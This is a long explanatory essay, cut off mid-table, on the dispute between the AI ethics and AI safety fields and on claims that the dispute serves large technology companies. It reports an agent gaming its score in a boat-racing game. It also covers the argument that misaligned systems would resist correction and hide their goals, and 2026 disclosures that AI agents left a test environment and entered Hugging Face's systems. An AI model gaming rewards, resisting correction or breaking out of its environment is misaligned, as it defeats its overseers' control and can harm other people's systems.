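# The "ethics versus safety" dispute in AI, and whether it serves large technology companies

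## What are AI ethics and AI safety, and how did they come to be seen as rivals?

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that deal with the effects of artificial intelligence on people. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems in use. AI safety aims to keep capable AI systems reliable and under control, and to prevent catastrophe. The fields overlap, and most people in both want governments to regulate the companies that build AI. Since about 2022, though, journalists and many of the researchers have described the fields as rival camps, and people in each have accused the other of helping the largest technology companies.

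Much of the argument depends on a contrast between present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and poor working conditions. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, which would include a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002, and bioethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quote a version of his wording when they complain about doomsayers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that people in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

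People in both fields want their concerns on the policy agenda, the set of problems that lawmakers and officials are actively considering. Much of their quarrel comes from the belief that the agenda has room for only one field's concerns.

### What each field works on

A company might train a model on its past hiring decisions and use it to rank new applicants. The model learns to predict whom the company's managers would have picked, so if they favoured men, it will score men higher. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not fix this, because other details of a résumé (a women's college, a sports team, a year's gap) carry much of the same information. Amazon built such a tool and dropped it after its engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

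An ethics researcher who studies such a tool first has to choose a measure of fairness. The researcher could check whether it shortlists men and women at the same rate, whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, or whether a score of 80 means the same chance of being a good hire in both groups. These measures conflict, because when the share of qualified applicants differs between the groups, no imperfect tool can give scores that mean the same thing for both and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. Somebody therefore has to decide which unfairness matters more. The researcher then asks who made that decision, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and whether the company should have automated shortlisting at all.

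A standard example from AI safety comes from a boat-racing video game. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent, a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, to maximise its score in the game. They assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat crashed into things, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it outscored human players. The training process had worked correctly, but it had optimised the score, which was only a stand-in for what the researchers wanted.

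Safety researchers worry about the same gap in far more capable systems. Häggström (2024), a mathematician on the safety side of the divide, explains their reasoning in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The argument has two parts. The first is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very capable system need not share human values. The second is that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful whatever the final goal is. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction, and to hide the mismatch until it could no longer be corrected. The task of giving AI systems the goals that people want them to have is called alignment.

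The two fields differ in their methods and funding. Ethics researchers audit deployed systems, interview the people those systems affect, and draw on law, sociology and history. Their two main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Universities, public research councils and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur fund much of the work, and technology companies have also employed ethics teams. Safety researchers write theory, model how AI could go wrong and run experiments on AI systems. They publish at general machine-learning conferences, on AI companies' websites and on web forums such as LessWrong. Much of their funding comes from those companies and from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available.

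Safety writers speak of agents, incentives and utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes), while ethics writers speak of fairness and accountability, according to the essay *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* recommends listening for such words to work out who is speaking and why. This is useful but unreliable, because the terms change meaning. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* describes a time when "AI safety" meant practical matters like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

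### Separate beginnings

The two fields developed separately. Bristow and colleagues trace the ideas behind AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, though the present community formed much later, around people who wanted to reduce existential risk. One of them, the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley in 2000. The institute was obscure for years, and Kaste recalls in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that NPR, an American radio network, first visited in 2011. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership in 2014.

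Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated part of the worry as problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Its running example is a cleaning robot. One problem is how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room. Another is how to stop it from earning its reward by covering a mess instead of removing it. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

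AI ethics has different origins, which Bristow and colleagues list as work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the academic field that examines how societies shape technology. Two conferences in the field, FAccT and AIES, first met in 2018. At FAccT in March 2021, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors presented "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. A dispute over the paper had already ended Gebru's time at Google.

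By August 2022 there was enough bad feeling for the journalist Kelsey Piper to write about it in Vox. She described two groups who often worked on similar problems. Understanding what goes on inside a model, for instance, helps with finding discrimination and also with finding deception. But the two groups were, in her account, "two camps that sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics people thought that the alignment people were ignoring real problems in favour of ones that might never arrive, and Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, conceded publicly that some on his side did just that. Many alignment people thought that ethics work inside the big companies was glorified public relations. (Many of them, Piper added, thought the same of other people's alignment work.)

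Climate scientists who study heat waves now do not resent those who model the end of the century. Piper suspected that AI researchers resented each other's work because public attention was scarce and every rival project seemed to take some of it. This was an instinct, and she had no data for it, but it fits how little outsiders knew about the two fields. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had gone to work on safety at OpenAI that year, admitted in a talk in November 2022 that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms. Häggström reports that Aaronson had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

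### 2023: two letters and an editorial

ChatGPT came out that same month, and an open letter soon brought the quarrel to a much larger audience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in late March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and the businessman Elon Musk both signed, and by early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures.

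Parts of the letter raised concerns common in AI ethics. The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about such risks. They asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and liability for harm. Their first footnote lists "Stochastic Parrots" alongside *Superintelligence*.

The people cited in that footnote objected to the letter. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute that Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the letter's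 recommendations, and pointed out that they had made some of them in 2021, but thought these were buried under "fearmongering and AI hype". They blamed longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for their products' outputs.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and named three: the exploitation of workers and taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right that the letter does not mention workers or data. But they overstated the case on synthetic media and power, which the signatories did raise, though only as future problems.

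The second statement was much shorter. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei also signed. The press release called it crucial to address harms that people were already experiencing, but the sentence reported around the world did not mention them.

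In March 2023, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed the pause letter. Two months later, executives from all three companies signed the extinction statement. Complying with the letter would have meant pausing work on their next models for six months, while the statement committed them to nothing in particular. Their choice need not have been cynical, since a person can believe in a danger and still think a six-month pause is a bad remedy. Even so, industry leaders were publicly warning about their own products while continuing to build them.

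In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors complained, in a passage quoted by Bristow and colleagues, that doomsday talk let "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion of risks and rules. Within weeks, two Cambridge-connected scholars of existential risk objected. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their more serious objection was about the burden of proof. They argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and they did not see how the editors could have shown that a risk leading AI scientists took seriously was improbable enough. They compared the editors' position with that of the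 managers who overruled their own engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986.

The analogy is only partly fair. Those engineers had designed the part that failed and had data on it, but nobody in 2023 had built the kind of AI in question, as Price and Connelly admitted. But their point about the burden of proof does not depend on the analogy. The editors had argued about who benefits from talk of extinction and what issues it displaces, and neither is evidence about how likely extinction is.

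By July people were speaking of a schism, a word Bender rejected in a post titled *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism is a split in something that was once whole, and she was right that these two fields never were. Their conferences, founding texts and funders were different from the start. She was not calling for the fields to unite either, since Bristow and colleagues cite her post as an example of the view that the safety field's concerns contain nothing of value. But fields with separate origins can still compete for the same reporters, officials and grants. From 2023 these two plainly did, or at least believed they did, so it is fair to call them rivals.

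The rivalry was also lopsided. In 2024 Häggström set out to describe two camps that accused each other equally of taking attention away from their own concerns, but he reports that he found no such symmetry. Demands that the other side keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety people rarely objected to ethics work itself, but they were annoyed at being told that their own subject was harmful and should be dropped. Häggström says openly that he sympathizes with the safety camp, and a critic could answer that a camp with ministers and chief executives already listening has little need to ask anyone else to be quiet. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024), everyone now supported "AI safety", but each speaker meant something different by it.

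### Summer and autumn 2026

For most of this period the safety side argued from theory, laboratory tests and minor incidents. That changed in late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software and employed Margaret Mitchell when she criticised the pause letter. Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own agents roughly a week later, and Meta also came forward, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts. In late August OpenAI and a group of outside researchers published fuller accounts showing that the Hugging Face incident was larger than it had first appeared.

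On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, publicly resigned, writing on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in every domain. Around the same time, several more safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced that they were leaving.

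Amodei answered on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies had to slow improvements to their models' capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports his two reasons. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him what a more capable group of agents might do. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get the same kind of access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this step. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and coordination across the world would come last. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Neither Altman nor Amodei had been among the prominent signatories of a letter asking for a pause three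 and a half years earlier.

The following week, President Trump told an audience at a technology conference that the robots were not going to take over and that the whole thing was a hoax. He was speaking through the phone of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Free Press Journal, he again called it a hoax on his own social network, compared it to the claims of Russian election interference, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

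The old dispute continued. The Nation, a magazine of the American left, took the disclosures as proof that the danger was real and called for aggressive regulation. It also complained that a surprisingly large number of progressive AI critics had dismissed them as marketing. Gebru, asked to debunk one widely read account of the Hugging Face incident, replied that she had not spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster is not real.

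### More than two factions

By then a map with two camps on it was no longer much use. A guide that NPR published on 26 September, NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, sorts the participants into these groups:

| Faction | Position |
|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | AI will cure diseases and raise living standards, so governments should speed it up. The tech right adds that the United States has to stay ahead of China. |
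| Populist right | AI threatens jobs, children and traditional values, and gives technology companies too much political power. |
| Safetyists | Advanced AI could kill everyone. Researchers and campaigners should say so and press for regulation. |
| Effective altruists | Reducing the chance of catastrophe does the most good for present and future people, so donors should fund that work. |
| AI ethics | Society should deal with the harms AI already causes. Talk of a hypothetical superintelligence can distract from them. |
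| AI as a normal technology | AI is powerful, but both the utopian and the dystopian stories about it are wrong. |

NPR's list separates safetyists from effective altruists because the altruists mostly supply money while the safetyists do research and campaign. But it lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist, although he has spent more than two decades on research and campaigning. Companies do not fit into single rows either. In the same month that NPR listed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the founders of a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation, the company's chief executive endorsed a slower pace.

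That month, despite their opposing politics, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Trump, appeared at the same Washington conference to call for strict limits on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a national regulator and to cut China off from American AI altogether.

This variety was not entirely new. Bristow and colleagues had already listed open-source developers, security professionals, libertarians and people speaking for poorer countries as groups that the two stereotypes left out. But in 2023 observers sorted people by which harms they worried about, and by September 2026 they usually sorted them by how fast they wanted AI development to go. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes one side that fears losing control of the technology, another that sees losing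 the race as the only danger, and a middle group that wants guardrails without a halt. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* describes nearly the same division, with warring camps and a cautious middle. This division has no obvious place for people who, like Bender and Gebru, think that talk of machines taking over is fantasy but that the companies still need strict regulation.

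## What does it mean to say that the dispute serves large technology companies?

Nearly everyone in this dispute has accused somebody else of helping the technology companies. They have meant three different things by it:

- Talk of existential risk helps companies, because it takes attention away from present harms.
- Talk of present harms helps companies when people use it to dismiss existential risk.
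- The quarrel itself helps companies, whichever side is right, because it weakens the coalition for regulation. This is the divide-and-rule claim.

Each accusation puts a different pair of groups on the same side. Häggström points out that people have proposed all three possible alliances between ethics, safety and accelerationism. Émile Torres, a critic of the safety field, groups safety people with accelerationists because both came out of the same futurist movements, and expects the safety people to join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Another pairing appeared in a public debate in June 2023, when Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks talk of extinction distracts from real problems, argued alongside Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, against the idea that AI is an existential threat. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists.

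These are claims about cause and effect, and more than one of them can be true. A company could gain from talk of extinction while Congress is considering a privacy law, and a year later gain from ridicule of that talk if Congress is then considering safety tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### Talk of extinction as a help to companies

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes a recent version of the first accusation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He begins with a comparison to tobacco. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do the reverse and publicise dangers, but future ones. In spring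 2023, European lawmakers negotiating the AI Act were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. In his account, warnings about the end of civilisation made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control what they had built.

For this to work, four things have to happen in turn:

| Link | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction win the attention of reporters and officials. | News coverage and official speeches stay much as they were. |
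| Attention to present harms falls. | Coverage, funding and research on present harms hold steady or grow. |
| Lawmakers drop or weaken rules on present harms. | They pass the rules anyway, or weaken them for some unrelated reason. |
| Companies escape liability or expense. | Rules on future dangers cost them just as much, or older laws already make them liable for present harms. |

Kayser-Bril's evidence is strongest for the first link. He cites an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 that do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up.

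His only evidence for the third link is a sequence of events. He writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after the speech. But her Commission didn't formally propose delaying parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Officials defended the proposal as a way to make European companies more competitive, a goal they could have had even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

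The second link is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention, money or political effort for present harms. Häggström explains why the effect could be either a reduction or an increase. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on catastrophe, and the number on catastrophe then rises to 50. If editors will print only 100 in total, the number on present harms falls to 50. But if the alarm makes editors more interested in the whole subject and they print 150, the number on present harms rises to 100. The share on present harms still falls, from 80% to 67%, so a critic who counts shares and a defender who counts articles could both claim to be right.

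In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues test the accusation more strictly. Most of them are philosophers, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They ask whether each effect that critics blame on talk of extinction has happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. One such effect is investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), which grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They add that even if fear had brought in the money, some of it could have paid for work on present harms.

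They are probably right about ChatGPT. But their last point addresses only the distraction hypothesis, and the accusation is broader. A company that raises more money because its product sounds frighteningly powerful has gained, even if nobody was distracted. Bristow and colleagues list several such gains, including publicity, easier recruitment, more influence over policy, and rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

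Some of these gains are hard to combine. The *Nature* editors, in an extract published by the AI Now Institute as *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, thought that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". People who fear burdensome rules expect the same image to strengthen those arguments. They worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. If a government frightened by talk of extinction passed a strict licensing law, that would be evidence against the editors' view and possibly evidence of regulatory capture. A critic therefore has to say which gain the companies are supposedly getting before citing a law as proof of it.

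### Dismissing extinction as a help to companies

Tobacco companies played down the danger of their product, and some safety writers expect AI companies to do the same. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares AI companies with oil companies, which rejected public concern about climate change even though they knew it was justified. AI researchers and executives likewise have livelihoods to protect, and their companies have to worry about legal liability and lost profits. These interests would explain why a company denies a danger. According to the second accusation, present harms also give the company something respectable to talk about instead.

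A company, or a critic it can quote, could convince lawmakers that extinction is science fiction and that they should deal with present harms. Lawmakers would then drop the rules meant to prevent catastrophe, such as tests that a frontier model must pass before release, which would save the company time and money.

Surveys of lawmakers could show that the remarks changed nobody's mind. Lawmakers might also drop the rules for another reason, such as fear of losing ground to China. Or they might act on the company's stated concerns and pass strict laws on discrimination and privacy. Those laws could cost the company more than the safety tests would have, in which case it would have lost money by changing the subject.

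A case from California fits this chain at least in part. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues reasonably use this to show that talk of extinction had not distracted him from present harms. But someone making the opposite accusation, that talk of present harms distracts from catastrophic risk, would predict roughly the same decisions. Newsom justified the veto partly by arguing that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models, which could prove just as disruptive. He also said that it could burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation. If he would have vetoed the bill because of that burden alone, the argument about smaller models did not affect the outcome.

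### The quarrel as a help to companies

The plainest statement of the divide-and-rule claim is Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the weekly briefing of this AI policy newsletter, published the article in mid-May 2024, in the week he opened the newsletter to the public, and summarised it in the first public issue as his own argument. It has four premises:

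1. The technology industry is lobbying hard to avoid regulation, and spends far more on this than safety groups spend on advocacy.
2. Both camps want regulation, and they often support the same proposals once these are on the table.
3. The camps are nevertheless busy fighting each other.
4. Fighting among supporters of regulation makes it easier for companies to stop regulation altogether.

Hashim concludes that the camps should join forces against the industry's lobbyists, and that "anything else is playing right into Big Tech's hands."

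He considers himself part of the safety community, and he wrote in reply to people such as the computer scientists Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji, who accuse that community of distracting from present harms. The truce he offers would require these critics to drop an accusation that he hardly answers. Even if companies are the larger obstacle to regulation, safety groups could also be drawing attention away from algorithmic bias.

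Hashim's second and fourth premises are also in tension. If both camps support the same laws when it matters, it is unclear what harm their quarrel does. His own examples, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, both went through while the quarrel was most intense. Hashim could reply that a united coalition would have won stronger versions, which is possible, but he gives no evidence for it. To show that the tactic is working, he quotes Senator Todd Young, who had become more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken. But Hashim attributes this to closed-door meetings with lobbyists, which can happen whether or not ethics and safety researchers get along. His evidence that companies encourage the quarrel is a remark by Meta's Nick Clegg that current problems deserve attention ahead of speculative ones. That remark fits the accusation about dismissing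 extinction equally well.

The dispute could serve companies if researchers use up time and credibility attacking each other, so that lawmakers hear conflicting advice or quote one camp against the other. Lawmakers then pass weaker rules than a united coalition would have won, and companies save money. Evidence against this explanation would include hearing records showing that both camps testified for the same bill, or that lawmakers who opposed a bill never mentioned the disagreement. The strongest evidence against it would be that bills with united support fail just as often as bills that divide the camps. Schneier on Security made a weaker complaint in 2023, that the factions' coded language and contradictory demands were undermining society's ability to deal with AI, which could be true even if no company gained from it.

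The accusations are hard to tell apart in practice. In the week that Hashim published his article, four senators released a long-awaited plan for AI policy. According to the first public issue of Transformer, they called for $32 billion a year in research spending and asked Senate committees to look into bioweapons and artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Venkatasubramanian said he felt betrayed, while the industry association TechNet thought the plan would make America more competitive. A critic of the safety field could cite the passages on general intelligence as evidence that concern about extinction had taken over the agenda. Hashim could say that a divided coalition had received recommendations when it needed laws. But the senators might have written much the same plan if neither camp had existed, since the industry was lobbying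 hard and Congress seldom passes laws on technology.

Hashim has since become less hopeful about the alliance he asked for. In *AI populism's safety problem* (2026), he wrote that the foundations of a coalition concerned with both catastrophic and near-term risks "look shaky".

### Motive, effect and truth

A company can set out to gain from a public argument, gain from it by luck, or gain nothing. Kayser-Bril considers whether AI executives agreed on their strategy at a secret meeting in 2023, as tobacco executives had done in 1953. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story of existential risk worked and pushed ahead with it. This would be intentional without requiring a plot, and some executives could have believed the story from the beginning. People outside the companies can also help them without knowing it. Bristow and colleagues warn that well-meaning academics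 and campaigners may promote corporate interests when they talk about existential risk.

An executive's warnings about extinction can benefit his company even if his fear is sincere, as defenders of the executives often say it is. If a chief executive who sincerely fears extinction tells a Senate committee so, and the committee spends the year on the subject and drops a bill on automated hiring, his company has gained, and his sincerity does not help rejected job applicants. Warnings can also hurt the company of a cynic who talks about extinction to avoid regulation, if the senators are so alarmed that they ban his next model. Swoboda and colleagues consider the strategy risky for this reason, because frightened politicians may regulate more. A diary or a leaked memo can show what an executive believed, but finding the effect of his words requires working out what lawmakers would have done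 without them.

Judging a claim by its source or by who profits from it, rather than by the reasons for it, is known as the genetic fallacy. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. The same reasoning applies to both camps in the dispute, so whether existential risk is real does not depend on whether Meta profits when people dismiss it or OpenAI profits when people fear it.

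Motives matter when somebody asks to be taken at their word. If the only evidence for a danger were the word of executives whose companies gain from fear of it, it would be sensible to discount their testimony heavily. An argument that anyone can check, or a warning from an academic with no stake in the industry, should be discounted much less.

How much a distraction would matter also depends on whether the risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, calls existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, lawmakers waste any time they spend on it, but if she is wrong, giving other problems somewhat less attention may be justified, even if companies benefit.

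### Is the complaint really about status?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety side, thinks that complaints about distraction have little to do with scarce attention. He argues that the same complaint would sound odd on other subjects. Nobody tells reporters to stop writing about police incompetence because it distracts from police corruption, and hardly anybody calls health reform a distraction from climate change. If stories about incompetent police officers are popular, editors will probably want more stories about corrupt ones too. Bristow and colleagues cite his September 2023 post as an example of safety people dismissing ethics concerns as arguments about status.

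Byrnes suggests another explanation for the complaint, though few people would consciously think of it this way. A government that acts on extinction risk implicitly admits that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong. Yudkowsky's other opinions then gain credibility and Gebru's lose it, including her opinions on present harms. This does not happen with the police, because the people who complain about incompetence are mostly the same people who complain about corruption. The complaint sounds more natural in another of Byrnes's examples, where an American progressive might call military action against drug cartels a distraction from methadone clinics and poverty reduction. The two sets of advocates in that case oppose each other on almost everything.

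Health reform and climate policy are a good test of this because they have competed. In 2009 the Democrats controlled Congress and tried to pass laws on both. Health reform took up much of the Senate's time and became law in March 2010, and that July the Senate gave up on the climate bill. Yet "health reform is a distraction" never became a standard complaint among climate campaigners, many of whom wanted both laws. Byrnes's explanation fits this well. But the example shows that a trade-off can be real even when few people complain about it, so complaints are a poor guide to whether one exists. Ethics researchers could be complaining because of status and still be right that they are losing attention.

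One reader of the post had a simpler explanation, which is that people who find existential risk absurd call it a distraction because they do not see it as a real problem. They are like a police reformer who finds the newspapers full of articles about officers possessed by demons. This also explains why health and climate campaigners seldom call each other's causes distractions, since most of them believe in both problems. It explains the imbalance Häggström found too, because safety people generally accept that present harms are real.

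Byrnes replied that people are usually diplomatic about the strange beliefs of their allies. A climate scientist who thinks some environmentalists hold mystical ideas about the Earth will probably praise their concern for forests and change the subject. Byrnes has a point about tone. Disbelief is enough to explain why ethics researchers object to talk of extinction, but the joint reply to the pause letter also attacked longtermism by name, which looks more like a contest between groups.

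Another, more practical difference is that health and climate each have their own ministries, committees and specialist reporters, while ethics and safety researchers have to share theirs. Sharing a subject gives two groups who already distrust each other something to fight over, though the police example suggests that it does not by itself make people rivals.

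## How separate are the two research fields?

All of these accusations are based on the assumption that there are two camps. Public quarrels between a few well-known people are weak evidence of that, since thousands of researchers publish on the harms of AI and most never write an open letter. Publication records cover far more people, and two recent studies used them. The first examined who writes papers with whom, and the second measured how often papers in one field discuss the other.

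### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected all 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The others are FAccT, AIES and a smaller meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning. To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords let in too much irrelevant work, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and discard any paper whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

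A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and just under 10% mixed. Authors were labelled the same way, based on the keywords in all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their main result was that 83.1% of the links joined two members of the same camp. They used this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

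This number is meaningful only when compared with what random mixing would give. Of the 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% were pure ethics and 51% were mixed. If they all picked their co-authors at random, about 7% of links would join two safety authors (0.27 × 0.27), about 5% would join two ethics authors and about 26% would join two mixed authors. In total, 38% of links would join people with the same label.

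But 38% is the right benchmark only if mixed authors count as a third group, and the published figures rule this out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of the safety camp's links stay inside it, and 68.2% of the ethics camp's. For every 100 links between the camps, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a camp, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published overall figure, so that figure can't include links to a third group.

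The paper does not explain what happened to the mixed authors, but the researchers presumably sorted them into whichever camp their keywords favoured. Under the paper's definitions, a pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because the joint paper would have put a keyword from the other list on at least one of their records. Every link between the camps must therefore involve a mixed author. If the mixed authors split in the same ratio as the pure ones, 27 to 22, the camps would hold 55% and 45% of the authors. Random mixing would then keep just over 50% of links within a camp (0.55² + 0.45²).

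The 83.1% figure is well above chance, but it is a weaker result than it sounds, and the paper can't be right to describe these links as joining people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". Some of the excess over chance also comes from the method. When two people write a safety paper together, its keywords go onto both their records, which makes them look more alike. Researchers in any subject also mostly write with people who share their topic. Roytburg and Miller do not give a figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, which would show whether 83% is unusual.

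They call the divide a schism, which is hard to reconcile with 51% of authors being mixed. One stray keyword is enough to count an author as mixed, and the safety list includes words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation". But stray keywords cannot fully explain the overlap, because only about 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. Authors mostly become mixed as they publish more, probably by writing some papers on each side. If every author's papers were drawn at random from the whole collection, at least 59% of authors with two or more papers would be mixed, which is not much higher than the real figure. Researchers do specialise, but many of them publish in both fields at some point.

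Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, although their results are about authors rather than papers. A shared co-author, or a longer chain of co-authors, can connect two people who have never worked together. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers and found that the best-connected 5% of authors, around 230 people, lay on 88.1% of them. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few such people and would collapse without them.

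Their own control test undercuts this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random without changing the network, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from general patterns of co-authorship. A few heads of large research groups write with so many people that they would connect almost any two sets of authors.

Chains of co-authors connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But they connect only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. The ethics side is itself a loose collection of small groups, so the two fields are not closed camps.

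### How papers treat the other field

A lack of co-authorship between two fields can reflect hostility or simply a lack of reasons to work together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by examining the papers themselves. The study came out in March 2026, and its October revision covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics half consists of AIES and FAccT proceedings since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for that half they started with an older collection and added papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and MIRI.

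A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. High and low scores on the two scales give four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Typical paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
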